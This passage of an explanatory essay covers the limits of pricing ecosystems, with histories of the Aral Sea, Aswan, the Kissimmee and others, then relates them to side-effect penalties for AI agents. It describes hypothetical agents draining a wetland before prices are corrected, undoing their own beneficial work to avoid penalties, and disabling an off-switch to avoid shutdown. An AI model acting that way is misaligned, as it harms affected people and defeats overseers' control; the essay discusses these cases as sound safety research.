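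A simple model shows the size of the error. Suppose a region has 100 hectares of wetland, and one more hectare is worth 1,000/w when w hectares remain. The first hectare lost is worth 10, and each one after that is worth more. The true cost of shrinking the wetland from 100 hectares to w is the sum of these rising values, which is 1,000 × ln(100/w).

| Hectares lost | Cost at the starting price | True cost |
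|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 105 |
| 50 | 500 | 693 |
| 90 | 900 | 2,303 |
| 99 | 990 | 4,605 |
| 100 | 1,000 | No limit |

The starting price works well for the first 10 hectares but badly for the last 10. Updating the price as the wetland shrinks doesn't correct the total, because in this model the current price times the remaining area is always 1,000. The wetland's recorded value would stay the same even as 99% of it disappeared.

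Other economists, including Bockstael, Freeman and colleagues (2000) in *On Valuing Nature*, pointed out that people can't pay more than they have. The $33 trillion estimate was almost twice the world's income, so it can't be what the world would pay to keep its ecosystems.

Costanza's team had anticipated part of this in their 1997 paper, which accepts that the total value of ecosystems is infinite in one sense, because economies would stop without them. In a reply the following year, they defended the sum as a first approximation and compared it to GDP, which also multiplies prices by quantities without accounting for what life would be like with no production. On the income objection, they argued that people receive most of these services without paying, and that if everyone had to pay, prices and incomes would be very different, so today's income doesn't limit the services' total value.

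The comparison with GDP fairly defends the sum as an accounting total, but neither figure would help anyone decide whether to give up a whole system. Toman's objection is weaker against estimates for a particular marsh, where the proposed change is small enough that the price stays roughly constant.

### What a loss reveals

Studies of small changes can price only the benefits that researchers thought to look for. Economists were able to measure some of the largest benefits after a species had almost disappeared from some places, because they could then compare those places with others.

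India once had tens of millions of vultures, which ate the carcasses of its cattle. In the mid-1990s, after the patent on the painkiller diclofenac expired, cheap versions reached Indian farms. Vultures that ate treated cattle died of kidney failure, and the vulture population fell by more than 95%. Scientists did not identify the drug as the cause until 2004, and India banned its veterinary use in 2006.

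Frank and Sudarshan (2024), in *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse*, estimated how the loss of India's vultures affected human death rates. They used habitat maps to identify districts that had suited vultures, then compared the change in death rates there with the change in other districts after farmers began using the drug that killed the birds. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a national health program. Death rates in the districts that lost their vultures rose by more than 4% relative to the others, or about 104,000 extra deaths a year between 2000 and 2005 and roughly half a million in all.

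The design assumes that nothing else made health worse in vulture districts at the same time. Frank and Sudarshan supported this with evidence on how the deaths could have happened: sales of rabies vaccine rose, which fits a growing number of dogs feeding on carcasses, and water quality got worse. The researchers put the damage at $69.4 billion a year by valuing each life at about $665,000. The estimate of deaths is more solid than the dollar figure, which would double if each life were valued at twice as much.

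People knew that vultures ate carcasses but not how many human lives depended on it, and nobody licensing a painkiller for cows had a reason to consider vultures. The birds' value was unmodelled for the regulator, and much of it was undiscovered for ornithologists, who knew the birds but not their effect on human death rates.

Frank (2024) found a similar chain in the United States in *The economic impacts of ecosystem disruptions*. Bats eat insects that damage crops. From 2006, a fungal disease called white-nose syndrome spread from county to county and killed most of the bats in many of the caves it reached. Because the disease reached counties in different years, Frank could compare counties that had just lost their bats with counties where it had not yet appeared.

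Farmers in the affected counties used 31.1% more insecticide, and infant deaths from causes other than accidents and homicide rose by 7.9%. Frank calculated that this amounted to 1,334 additional deaths. Farmers also lost about $26.9 billion between 2006 and 2017 from lower crop revenue and the cost of the extra insecticide. The link between insecticide and infant deaths is less certain than the link between bats and insecticide, because Frank had county-level data and no measurements of individual babies' exposure.

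An accountant could have valued the bats before the disease arrived, based on the insecticide they saved farmers. *Economic Importance of Bats in Agriculture* (Boyles, Cryan and colleagues, 2011) values them this way, with a central estimate of about $23 billion a year. That estimate covered farmers' costs but not the harm to infants, so part of the service's value remained undiscovered even though the service had a known price.

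### The ozone layer

Frank and Sudarshan needed districts without vultures for their comparison. The ozone layer covers everyone, so no such comparison is possible. It lies in the stratosphere, 9 to 22 miles up, and absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Chemists had to work out the danger to it from theory before the damage was visible.

Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia, sulfur dioxide and methyl chloride, and leaks could kill people. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, a chemist working for General Motors, led a search for a coolant that was neither poisonous nor flammable. The team chose a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), a very stable compound of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. In 1930 Midgley demonstrated its safety to other chemists by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it.

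The choice passed every test the team thought to apply. But the stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also let them last long enough to drift into the stratosphere. One of them, CFC-12, has a lifetime of more than 100 years, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022). Even in 1973, when James Lovelock and colleagues published measurements of a CFC over the Atlantic, they wrote that such compounds posed "no conceivable hazard".

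A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland asked where the gas eventually goes. In *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* (1974), they argued that ultraviolet light in the stratosphere would break CFCs apart and release chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can react again, so one atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. This is why even tiny amounts of a gas could matter. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but manufacturers disputed the theory and other uses continued.

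In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. Models based on Molina and Rowland's chemistry had predicted a slow, modest loss, mostly elsewhere in the stratosphere. They left out reactions on icy particles in polar clouds, which release chlorine in a form that destroys ozone quickly. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its processing software flagged readings under 180 Dobson units, the standard unit for ozone, as possible errors, and NASA had not yet published them.

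Midgley's team did not model the ozone layer in 1928. By 1984 models included it, but they lacked the reactions that mattered most over Antarctica. A model that has a variable for a resource but leaves out how an action affects that resource will still predict too little damage.

Governments then moved quickly to limit the production of ozone-depleting chemicals. They adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and every country has since ratified it, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). The treaty's Ozone Secretariat reports that the parties have phased out 99.5% of these chemicals. In Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025), the scientist Laura Revell said that unchecked emissions would have almost entirely destroyed the ozone layer by the middle of this century.

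The 2022 assessment projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2040 for most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full text of its successor, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of 2026. The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, but NOAA (2026) attributed its size to unusual weather and still expects recovery later this century. If chlorine and bromine had still been at their 2000 levels, the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger.

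However, the treaty does not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, estimate that this leakage could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about 7 years.

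### What accounts can give an optimizer

The physical accounts are probably more useful to a cautious optimizer than the prices. A designer who wants an agent to leave nature alone needs to know which quantities to keep constant and what their current levels are. Extent and condition accounts provide both, even for a marsh whose uses nobody has discovered. Far more countries have these figures than asset values.

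A designer could also write prices into the agent's objective, but prices that work for small changes can fail badly for large ones. In the earlier example of a region with 100 hectares of wetland, each drained hectare might yield crops worth 11. An optimizer that values every hectare of wetland at the starting price of 10 would gain 1 on each hectare it drained, so it would drain them all. If statisticians corrected the price after every hectare, the optimizer would stop after ten, when the price passes 11. But a fast optimizer could drain the whole wetland between two annual surveys, before anyone corrected the price.

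Even a prompt survey covers only what somebody has decided to measure, and statisticians can't enter a service in the accounts until researchers have identified it. That research often starts after the damage. CFCs spread in the 1930s, but the first warning about ozone came forty years later. In India, cheap diclofenac had been available for ten years before researchers discovered that it killed vultures. *Counting the cost of vulture decline* (Markandya, Taylor and colleagues, 2008) then estimated roughly 48,000 extra human deaths from rabies. Frank and Sudarshan's much larger estimate, which covers all causes of death, came out only in 2024.

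Governments are also slow to fund the measurement of natural systems that seem to be working. Several of the satellite instruments that track the stratosphere were due to retire within a few years of the 2022 assessment, and NOAA warned that without replacements scientists would be less able to explain changes in the ozone layer. At their November 2026 meeting, the parties to the Montreal Protocol discussed new monitoring stations but reached no decision. UNCEEA found accounts of individual species in only four countries, so in most of the world a collapse like that of India's vultures would not appear in the ecosystem accounts.

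## What did large engineering projects lose by treating nature as unused?

Engineers planned the twentieth century's largest water projects before ecosystem accounts were available. They accounted for irrigated land, electricity and flood damage, and often described water not used for irrigation, power or flood control as waste. The fate of the lakes, marshes and aquifers involved shows what a capable organization can overlook when it pursues a narrow objective in a real landscape.

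### The Aral Sea

In 1960 the Aral Sea, in what is now Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, was the world's fourth largest lake. *The Aral Sea* (Micklin, Aladin and colleagues, 2020) gives its area that year as 67,499 square kilometers and its volume as 1,089 cubic kilometers. Two rivers, the Syr Darya and the Amu Darya, brought in about 56 cubic kilometers of water a year. The lake had no outlet, so almost all of its water left by evaporation.

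The Aral Sea's evaporation looked like waste to people who wanted to irrigate the desert. The Russian climatologist Aleksandr Voeikov had called the sea a "useless evaporator" and a "mistake of nature", and according to National Geographic (2015), Soviet water officials often cited him between the 1920s and the 1960s. Siegelbaum's *Desiccation of the Aral Sea* quotes a 1939 speech in which the head of Uzbekistan's Communist Party complained that the Amu Darya emptied into the sea "without benefit" while nearby farmland lacked water.

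*Desiccation of the Aral Sea* (Micklin, 1988) reports that planners predicted in the 1950s and 1960s that more irrigation would shrink the sea. Several experts thought this was a good trade because a cubic meter of river water would earn far more on a field than in the sea. They counted only crop income and the sea's tangible economic benefits. They also made the mistake of valuing every cubic meter the same, like pricing the last hectare of a wetland the same as the first. That reasoning favors taking all the water, and these experts did regard the sea's reduction to a small brine lake as desirable.

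The harm from further irrigation was hard to predict from the record up to 1960 alone. Farmers in the basin had expanded irrigation from 3 million hectares in 1900 to 5 million in 1960 without measurably reducing the flow into the sea, which suggested that another million hectares would be almost harmless. Irrigation had weakened the spring floods, so less water evaporated from the river deltas, and this offset the water the crops used. By the 1960s, little more water could be saved this way. Irrigation's net water use then doubled, from about 40 cubic kilometers in 1960 to 80 in 1980.

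By the start of 1987 the Aral Sea had lost 40% of its area and two thirds of its volume, and its salinity had risen from about 10 grams per liter to 27. The fishing fleet, which had landed 48,000 tonnes in 1957, was catching nothing by the early 1980s. Micklin cites 60,000 lost jobs, including those that depended indirectly on fishing. Siegelbaum puts employment in commercial fishing at only 3,000 in the late 1960s, which is probably a narrower count.

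Planners expected the shrinking Aral Sea to leave behind mostly harmless salts at first, and they thought a hard crust of sodium chloride would later hold the toxic ones in place. No such crust had appeared by 1988, and Soviet scientists estimated that the wind was carrying 43 million tonnes of salt a year onto the surrounding land. The smaller sea also moderated the local climate less. In the northern Amu Darya delta, the growing season became ten days shorter and cotton plantations had to switch to rice, even though planners had diverted the rivers largely to grow cotton.

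The Aral Sea had also isolated the island of Vozrozhdeniya, where the Soviet military tested biological weapons from the early 1950s. By 2001 the water had fallen so far that the island had joined the mainland, and officials had worried that infected rodents might carry surviving germs across. Irrigation planners probably did not consider this risk, since the weapons program was secret.

The planners knew the Aral Sea would be lost, so its loss came from their priorities and their power to impose them. Fishery experts had foreseen by the 1950s that the native fish would disappear. National Geographic's *A Soviet sea, killed by an obsession with 'white gold'* reports that Soviet experts thought the sea worth sacrificing to make the desert bloom, and the fishing towns could not vote the planners out. Ignorance explains more of the wider damage. Resources' *The Disappearing Aral Sea* reports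 that planners recognized they would harm the sea but failed to anticipate other consequences. Even so, a few scientists had warned of serious harm, and the planners ignored them.

Better forecasts did not change the policy either. In 1975 a commission concluded that irrigation at current levels would eventually reduce the Aral Sea to a small, very salty reservoir. It predicted a water level of 46.3 meters for 1990, assuming irrigation would become more efficient. According to EBSCO's *Supreme Soviet Declares the Aral Sea a Disaster Area*, nobody made those improvements, and the actual level was 38 meters.

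Soviet engineers proposed diverting Siberian rivers to solve Central Asia's water shortage. In *The Siberian Water Transfer Schemes*, Micklin traces these plans to the Stalin era, when they were part of an effort to transform the area's environment. The first stage would have moved 27 cubic kilometers of water a year, mainly for irrigation. Scientists and writers objected that the diversion would damage the regions losing the water, and the government stopped the work in 1986.

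Part of the sea was cheap to restore. In 2005 Kazakhstan and the World Bank completed a 13-kilometer dike and dam that keeps the Syr Darya's water in the small northern basin. The structure cost $23.2 million, or $85.8 million with related works along the river. Salinity fell, native fish returned from the river, and the annual catch rose from 695 tonnes in 2005 to 6,000 in 2016.

The northern Aral Sea held 23.5 cubic kilometers of water in July 2026, and its fishermen had landed 4,200 tonnes of fish in half a year, according to Kemelova's *Kazakhstan Steps Up Aral Restoration, Water Infrastructure and Conservation Reforms* (2026). The volume was well above the 18.9 cubic kilometers that UZ24's *Shimoliy Orolga suv qaytmoqda* (2026) gives for 2022. But Micklin and Aladin's team estimated 28.8 for 2018, so the recent gains probably only make up for an earlier decline. Kazakhstan plans to rebuild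 the dam and raise the volume to 34 cubic kilometers.

The dam also deprives the much larger southern sea of water, and its eastern basin dried out completely in the summer of 2014. Micklin and colleagues calculate that refilling the whole Aral would take more than a century, even if river inflow returned to 56 cubic kilometers a year from its 1992–2011 average of 8.8. Irrigation accounts for 92% of the water people withdraw in the basin, so full restoration would require farmers to give up a large share of their irrigated land.

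### The Kissimmee River

The Kissimmee River once wound 103 miles through central Florida, across a floodplain up to three miles wide that stayed wet for much of the year. After hurricanes flooded the region in 1947, Congress approved a plan to control the water. During the 1960s the US Army Corps of Engineers replaced the river with a canal 56 miles long and 30 feet deep.

The Corps was trying to prevent flood damage, and a dry floodplain also gave ranchers more pasture. But the slow floods had maintained marshes that fed fish and birds. The canal drained about two thirds of the floodplain, and the number of wintering waterfowl fell by more than 90%. With less marsh to slow it, polluted runoff from pastures reached Lake Okeechobee faster.

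In the late 1950s, before the digging began, the US Fish and Wildlife Service warned of harm to fish and wildlife. The Corps had this information, but its task was flood control. Floridians began campaigning to restore the river almost as soon as the canal was finished, and in 1992 Congress authorized a partial restoration.

By 2021 engineers had filled in 22 miles of the canal and reconnected 44 miles of river, for about $800 million. Digging the whole canal had cost roughly $35 million, or around $300 million in 2021 prices, so undoing two fifths of it cost more than twice as much as building all of it. Much of the money went to land, because people had moved onto the dry floodplain or put cattle on it, and the state had to buy about 100,000 acres before it could let the water back in. The rest of the canal remains because homes and farms still depend on it for flood protection.

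In the restored section, oxygen levels in the water have risen, and ducks and wading birds have returned. The engineers had two advantages that no one has at the southern Aral. Much of the old channel still existed beside the canal, and so did the earth the Corps had dug out.

### Silt behind the Aswan High Dam

Egypt built the Aswan High Dam between 1960 and 1970 to store floodwater, generate electricity and irrigate more land. An average of 84 cubic kilometers of water reached Aswan each year. Egypt and Sudan had established claims to 52, and planners saw much of the rest as wasted because it flowed into the Mediterranean.

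The floods also carried more than 100 million tonnes of silt a year, and the dam now traps nearly all of it. The designers expected this and set aside about 31 cubic kilometers at the bottom of the reservoir, enough to hold several centuries of silt. Their model therefore included the silt, but mainly as something that would take up storage space.

Farmers lost less from the Aswan High Dam than people often suppose, because the Nile had carried most of its silt out to sea. The silt that settled on the fields contained only a small fraction of the nitrogen that Egyptian farmers now apply as fertilizer. Brickmakers had also used river silt, and after the dam cut off their supply, many stripped topsoil from farmland until the government banned the practice.

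The damage at sea was more abrupt. The flood's nutrients had fed sardines off the delta, and the catch fell from about 18,000 tonnes in 1962 to less than 1,000 by the end of the decade. Egypt's overall Mediterranean catch made an unplanned recovery in the 1980s. In *Anthropogenic Enhancement of Egypt's Mediterranean Fishery*, Oczkowski, Nixon and colleagues (2009) traced nitrogen in the fish and concluded that fertilizer runoff and sewage now support 60–100% of the fishery's production.

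Nothing has replaced the silt that used to build up the coast. The sea had already begun to wear away parts of the Nile delta after Egypt built smaller dams upstream, and the High Dam made this worse. At the Rosetta mouth, the shore retreated by tens of meters a year or more until the government built sea walls around 1990, which protect only the stretches where they stand. Returning the silt would mean moving tens of millions of tonnes a year around the dam and along roughly 1,000 kilometers of river.

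Egypt probably still gained overall from the High Aswan Dam. *The Value of the High Aswan Dam to the Egyptian Economy* (Strzepek, Yohe and colleagues, 2008) compared Egypt's economy in 1997 with a model of the same economy under the old, irregular river, and put the dam's value at 2.7–4.0% of that year's GDP. But a national total doesn't show who bore the losses. The reservoir forced about 100,000 people, mostly Nubians, from their homes in Egypt and Sudan. Both governments knew this would happen and went ahead, so they were deciding whose losses mattered.

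### Sinking ground in the Central Valley

Farmers in California's Central Valley began pumping groundwater on a large scale in the 1920s. Water left underground earned them nothing, but it helped hold up the land.

Beneath the valley lie layers of sand and clay. The solid grains in each layer carry part of the weight above them, and the pressure of the water between the grains carries the rest:

σ′ = σ − u

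Here σ is the weight of the ground above each square meter, u is the water pressure, and σ′ is the load on the grains. Pumping lowers u, which increases σ′. If σ′ rises above the highest load the clay has ever carried, the grains rearrange and pack together permanently.

Suppose a site has 100 meters of clay in total, and pumping lowers the water level 30 meters below its previous low. Clay typical of the valley loses about a thousandth of its thickness for each meter of this decline, so the ground sinks 3 meters. If the water level later recovers completely, the clay expands by only about a hundredth of that, or 3 centimeters. The farmers have drawn 3 cubic meters of water from the clay under each square meter of land, and almost all of the space that held it is gone.

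The ground near Mendota sank by about 28 feet between 1925 and 1977. By 1970, more than 5,200 square miles of the San Joaquin Valley, the southern part of the Central Valley, had sunk by at least a foot. Canals then brought in river water, so farmers pumped less groundwater and the sinking slowed, but it returned with later droughts. Lees and Knight found in *Quantification of Record-Breaking Subsidence in California's San Joaquin Valley* (2024) that the valley sank by an average of almost an inch a year between 2006 and 2022.

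The first farmers to pump groundwater could not have known that it was helping to support the land, but engineers had noticed the sinking by the 1930s. State and federal agencies began studying it in the 1950s, partly because they wanted to build canals across the affected land. Pumping continued because a farmer who pumped got the whole crop and bore only a small part of the damage. California did not pass a statewide law to limit overpumping until 2014, and the law gives local agencies until the early 2040s to comply.

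The owners of canals, roads and wells have paid much of the cost of sinking ground. Borchers and Carpenter (2014), in *Land Subsidence from Groundwater Use in California*, estimated the cost for 1955–1972 at $1.3 billion in 2013 dollars. Sinking later cut the capacity of one stretch of the Friant-Kern Canal by about 60%, and in 2024 the canal's managers finished a ten-mile replacement that cost around $325 million. In 2025 the state's Department of Water Resources warned that, in the worst case, sinking could cut deliveries from California's main state-run water system by 87% by 2043.

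The Santa Clara Valley, near San Francisco, had the same problem earlier. The land stopped sinking around 1970, after water agencies imported river water and refilled the aquifer. The wells recovered, but parts of the valley remain more than ten feet lower than they were a century ago.

### Why a list of disasters misleads

Three of these four projects are known mainly for what went wrong, and critics publicized the side effects of the fourth, Aswan. A list like this can't show how often people regret using something that looked idle. Suppose engineers drain 1,000 marshes and 20 of the projects end badly. An author looking for bad endings could fill a book with those 20 and never mention the other 980.

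There is also a bias in the other direction, because losses that nobody notices go unlisted. The deaths that followed the collapse of India's vultures, for example, went uncounted for years. A fair estimate would require choosing projects without looking at how they turned out. Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2014) came close to this for construction budgets in *Should We Build More Large Dams?*, which examined 245 large dams and found that actual costs were on average 96% above the estimates. Doing the same for natural benefits is much harder, because few governments measured a river's fish or silt before they dammed it.

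A fairer list would include the Zuiderzee works in the Netherlands. The Zuiderzee was a shallow bay of the North Sea that regularly flooded the surrounding land during storms. After a severe flood in 1916, the Dutch parliament approved a plan to close it off. Engineers finished a 32-kilometer dam in 1932, which turned the bay into a freshwater lake, and between 1930 and 1968 they drained about 1,650 square kilometers for farms and towns. More than 400,000 people now live on that land.

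The project destroyed a herring and anchovy fishery, and the planners knew it would. They gave the loss some weight, and a 1925 law provided support for the fishermen. They also looked for harm outside the project. The physicist Hendrik Lorentz led a committee that spent eight years calculating how the dam would change tides and storm surges along the coast beyond it. The committee predicted higher water there, so engineers raised the coastal dikes and moved one end of the dam.

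Even so, the Dutch engineers overlooked that the bay's water was holding up the water table under the neighboring land. When they drained the Noordoostpolder in 1942, groundwater flowed toward it from the old land, and fields there dried out. For the next two areas they drained, they left a chain of lakes along the old shore to prevent this. Building in stages let them correct a mistake that they could not have fixed easily if they had drained everything at once. They had planned a further polder as well, but the government eventually abandoned it, and that part of the bay is now the Markermeer, a lake and protected wetland of 700 square kilometers.

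The Jonglei Canal, a project that was halted, would have carried White Nile water around the Sudd, one of the world's largest wetlands, in what is now South Sudan. About half the water that the river brings into the Sudd evaporates. In a 1959 treaty, Egypt and Sudan described this water as "lost in the swamps" and agreed to recover it. The canal they planned was about 360 kilometers long and would have added roughly 4 cubic kilometers a year to the Nile at Aswan, or about 5% of its flow.

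Digging of Sudan's Jonglei Canal began in 1978. The canal would have dried out part of the floodplain where Dinka, Nuer and Shilluk herders graze their cattle in the dry season. Officials knew about this grazing because a government team had studied it in the 1940s and 1950s. The wetland was saved by war rather than by a better estimate of its value. Rebels of the Sudan People's Liberation Army halted the work in 1984, when the canal was about two thirds complete.

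The canal was never finished, so nobody can measure what it would have destroyed. *Impact of the Sudd Wetland on the Nile Hydroclimatology* (Mohamed, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2005) used a climate model to simulate removing the whole wetland, a much larger change than the canal would have caused. In the simulation, rainfall across the region changed little, but the drained area became 4–6°C hotter in the dry season. Some South Sudanese politicians now want to revive the canal to relieve flooding, which affected about 735,000 people in 2024. They still have that choice, but if a government had completed the canal in the 1980s, the lost pasture might have been hard to restore.

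### How the value was hidden

| Resource | What it was doing | How planners overlooked it |
|---|---|---|
| Aral Sea | Supporting a fishery | Unweighted: they expected the loss and accepted it |
| Aral Sea | Covering toxic salts and moderating the climate | Largely undiscovered, though a few scientists gave warnings |
| Aral Sea | Isolating a weapons test site | Probably unmodelled |
| Kissimmee floodplain | Feeding fish and birds | Unweighted |
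| Nile silt | Building the coast and feeding sardines | Probably unweighted for the coast and unmodelled for the fish |
| Central Valley groundwater | Holding up the land | Undiscovered until the 1930s, unweighted afterward |
| Zuiderzee | Supporting a fishery | They gave the loss some weight |
| Zuiderzee | Holding up the neighboring water table | Undiscovered, or at least underestimated |
| Sudd | Watering dry-season pasture | Unweighted in the 1959 treaty |

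The entries for Aswan are the least certain, because it is hard to tell from a design what its designers considered and dismissed. Still, a large share of the entries in the table are cases of unweighted value. In those cases, somebody in or near the government had described the harm in advance, and more research would probably not have changed the decision. Undiscovered value produced the surprises, such as the salt storms and the sinking ground.

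### How far the comparison with an AI agent goes

Like the crop-growing robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the Aral planners had a fixed supply of a resource, river water, and an objective that rewarded using it on fields. An AI agent with the same objective would have the same reason to drain the sea. It could also make the same mistake about the seabed if its model included the planners' assumptions about chemistry.

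The planners differed from a single optimizer, though. Ministries competed, officials protected their careers, and outsiders could sometimes stop a project, as they did with the Siberian diversion. These projects also took decades, which gave critics time to organize and the Dutch time to learn from the Noordoostpolder. An agent that acts quickly leaves less time for criticism or learning, unless its designers slow it down or build in points where people can object.

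Proposals for impact measures assume a designer who wants to avoid side effects but can't list them all, whereas many planners of large engineering projects could have listed the main one. River water used up by cotton fields did not reach the Aral Sea, so a Soviet planner could have argued that the task required the sea to shrink and that its loss was not a side effect. Even a mandatory impact penalty doesn't help if the person choosing its weight, λ, has already decided that the sea is worth less than the cotton, because he can set λ low enough for the canals to go ahead.

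An impact penalty might have helped with the Aral Sea's salt storms, which the planners neither wanted nor expected. A penalty on lowering the sea would have counted against the canals even if no one understood the chemistry of the seabed. The Central Valley would have been harder to protect, even for a designer who cared about it. Thick clay drains slowly, so the ground can keep sinking for years after the pumps stop, and a penalty calculated on the day of pumping would miss most of the damage.

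## What counts as leaving nature alone?

Choosing the baseline for an impact penalty is easy in a room with a vase, because the vase stays whole unless somebody breaks it. Rivers, lakes and forests change on their own, so a river's earlier state differs from the state it would have been in without the agent. An agent that keeps the river close to one of these states may have to move it away from the other.

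### Three baselines and a river

Suppose an agent runs a farm on a plain crossed by a winding river. After three years, a flood will cut through one of the bends, and the river will settle in a new channel.

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began work. Suppose the agent plans for ten years and receives a penalty of 1 for each year in which the river lies outside its baseline channel. If the agent leaves the river alone, the river is outside that channel for the last seven years, and the penalties total 7. If building a levee would hold the river in place and reduce the agent's reward by only 3, the agent builds it. Researchers call this interference, because the agent stops a process that it didn't start and that its task gives it no reason to stop.

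The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the beginning. The river moves in that world too, so the agent loses nothing by leaving it alone, while building the levee loses it 3 in reward and adds 7 in penalties. This baseline causes trouble when the task is to change what would have happened. Suppose the new channel would run through a village, and the agent earns a single reward for diverting the river. In the baseline the village is under water, so the agent is penalized for every year the village stays dry. Once it has collected its reward, it avoids further penalties by breaching its own levee. Undoing one's own effects to return to the baseline is called offsetting.

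*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove this incentive. It compares the present state with the one that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized for the diversion once, at the step when it diverts the water. After that, the village would stay dry if the agent did nothing, so the agent has no reason to flood it.

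| Baseline | What the agent compares the river with | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Its channel on the first day | Building a levee to stop a natural change |
| Inaction | Its channel if the agent had never acted | Undoing a diversion that saved a village |
| Stepwise inaction | Its channel if the agent had done nothing in the latest step | Leaving a ditch open once the damage it will do has become the default |

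People sometimes want interference. Since 1963 the US Army Corps of Engineers has run structures in Louisiana that keep most of the Mississippi's flow from switching to the shorter Atchafalaya channel, because cities and factories depend on the river staying where it is. An agent can't learn from any of the three baselines whether people would rather have the old channel or the new one.

### The sushi and the vase

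Krakovna and colleagues tested all three baselines in gridworlds, small worlds of squares that an agent crosses one move at a time. They paired each baseline with three deviation measures. Unreachability measures how hard it has become to return to the baseline state. Relative reachability measures how many states have become harder to reach, and attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures how much the agent's ability to pursue other goals has changed.

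The agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 rounds, with no random exploration in the last 1,000. For each penalty in each gridworld, the team tried eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 300, kept the best one, and averaged the results over 20 runs with different random seeds. They scored the agent on a performance function it could not see, where 1 meant the behavior the designers wanted and 0 meant the behavior they feared.

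In the Sushi gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly with or without knocking the dish off the belt. With no penalty, it scored 0.8, so it usually left the sushi alone. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and AUP both scored 0. The agent knocked the dish off the belt because the customer eating it would have been an irreversible change from the starting state. Every penalty scored close to 1 with either of the other baselines.

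Unreachability also passed with the starting-state baseline, but only because the agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did. The penalty was therefore always at its maximum and did not affect the agent's choices.

The Vase gridworld reverses the problem. A vase will fall off a belt and break unless the agent removes it, which earns a reward of 50. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98. With the inaction baseline, the discounted versions of unreachability and relative reachability scored 0, because the agent rescued the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt. A version of relative reachability that counts only permanent losses avoided this problem because it didn't penalize the rescue, so the agent had nothing to offset. All penalties with the stepwise baseline did well.

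Turner and colleagues found the same pattern in their own five gridworlds. The AUP agent blocked a moving pallet it should have left alone when it used a starting-state baseline, put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt when it used an inaction baseline, and passed all five tests when it used the stepwise baseline.

These are early results from toy worlds, and the tuning made them look better. Krakovna and colleagues picked each penalty weight by looking at the hidden performance score. The failures are more convincing as a result, since no available weight prevented them, but the successes are less convincing because a designer who doesn't know what a marsh does has no such score to tune with. The agent also had a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing, and nobody has such a model for a river.

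The incentive to interfere isn't peculiar to these penalties. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, gave agents a bonus for staying able to do other tasks later, and defined interference precisely: the bonus creates an incentive to interfere if, with no task to do, the agent could earn more of it by departing from the default course of action. One of their examples fits the river. There are two states, an old channel and a new one. By default the river moves from old to new, and it can't go back. The agent can also hold it in the old channel, which keeps both channels available. If F(old) and F(new) are the chances that a later task will need each channel, the agent holds the river whenever

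F(old) > (1 − γ) · F(new)

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the agent interferes unless later tasks are at least 100 times as likely to need the new channel as the old one. Rewarding an agent for keeping options open can therefore lead it to prevent natural changes as well as to avoid causing damage. The remedy was to ignore future tasks that would have become impossible anyway. In the Sushi world, this cut interference from once per round to zero when the bonus was calculated exactly, and from 0.64 to 0.05 times per round when a small neural network estimated it.

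The remedy is harder to apply when outcomes depend on chance. In another example from the same paper, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should let this happen when it does, and should not break the vase the other 90% of the time. It therefore has to compare its effects with what would have happened on that particular occasion. This is possible in a simulator, which can rerun the occasion without the agent, but nobody can rerun a real wet winter to find out whether the river would have moved.

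### Damage that arrives late

In its simplest form, the stepwise baseline misses delayed damage. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole after one step. When it later hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on that step, so the agent never receives a penalty.

Turner and colleagues showed how large the error can be. In their example, somebody will switch the agent off unless it disables the off-switch in one of its first two steps, and one of the other goals in the penalty is to stay switched on. A one-step comparison gives a penalty of 1 unit for disabling the switch, because the agent could have disabled it on the next step instead. Comparing with an actual shutdown would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their discount factor of 0.996.

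The usual solution is an inaction rollout. The agent simulates one future in which it takes its planned action and then does nothing, and another in which it does nothing from the start. The vase lands and breaks in the first future and stays on its shelf in the second, and the penalty depends on this difference.

The designer has to choose how far ahead to simulate. Turner and colleagues ran their simulations up to step nine, which was enough in worlds where an episode lasted at most 20 steps. A simulation of that length doesn't include harm that happens on step ten. AUP does account for later steps, but it is calculated as if the agent would from then on do whatever is best for each goal. If the agent could still prevent the harm at step nine, the penalty therefore leaves it out, even if the agent never does prevent it.

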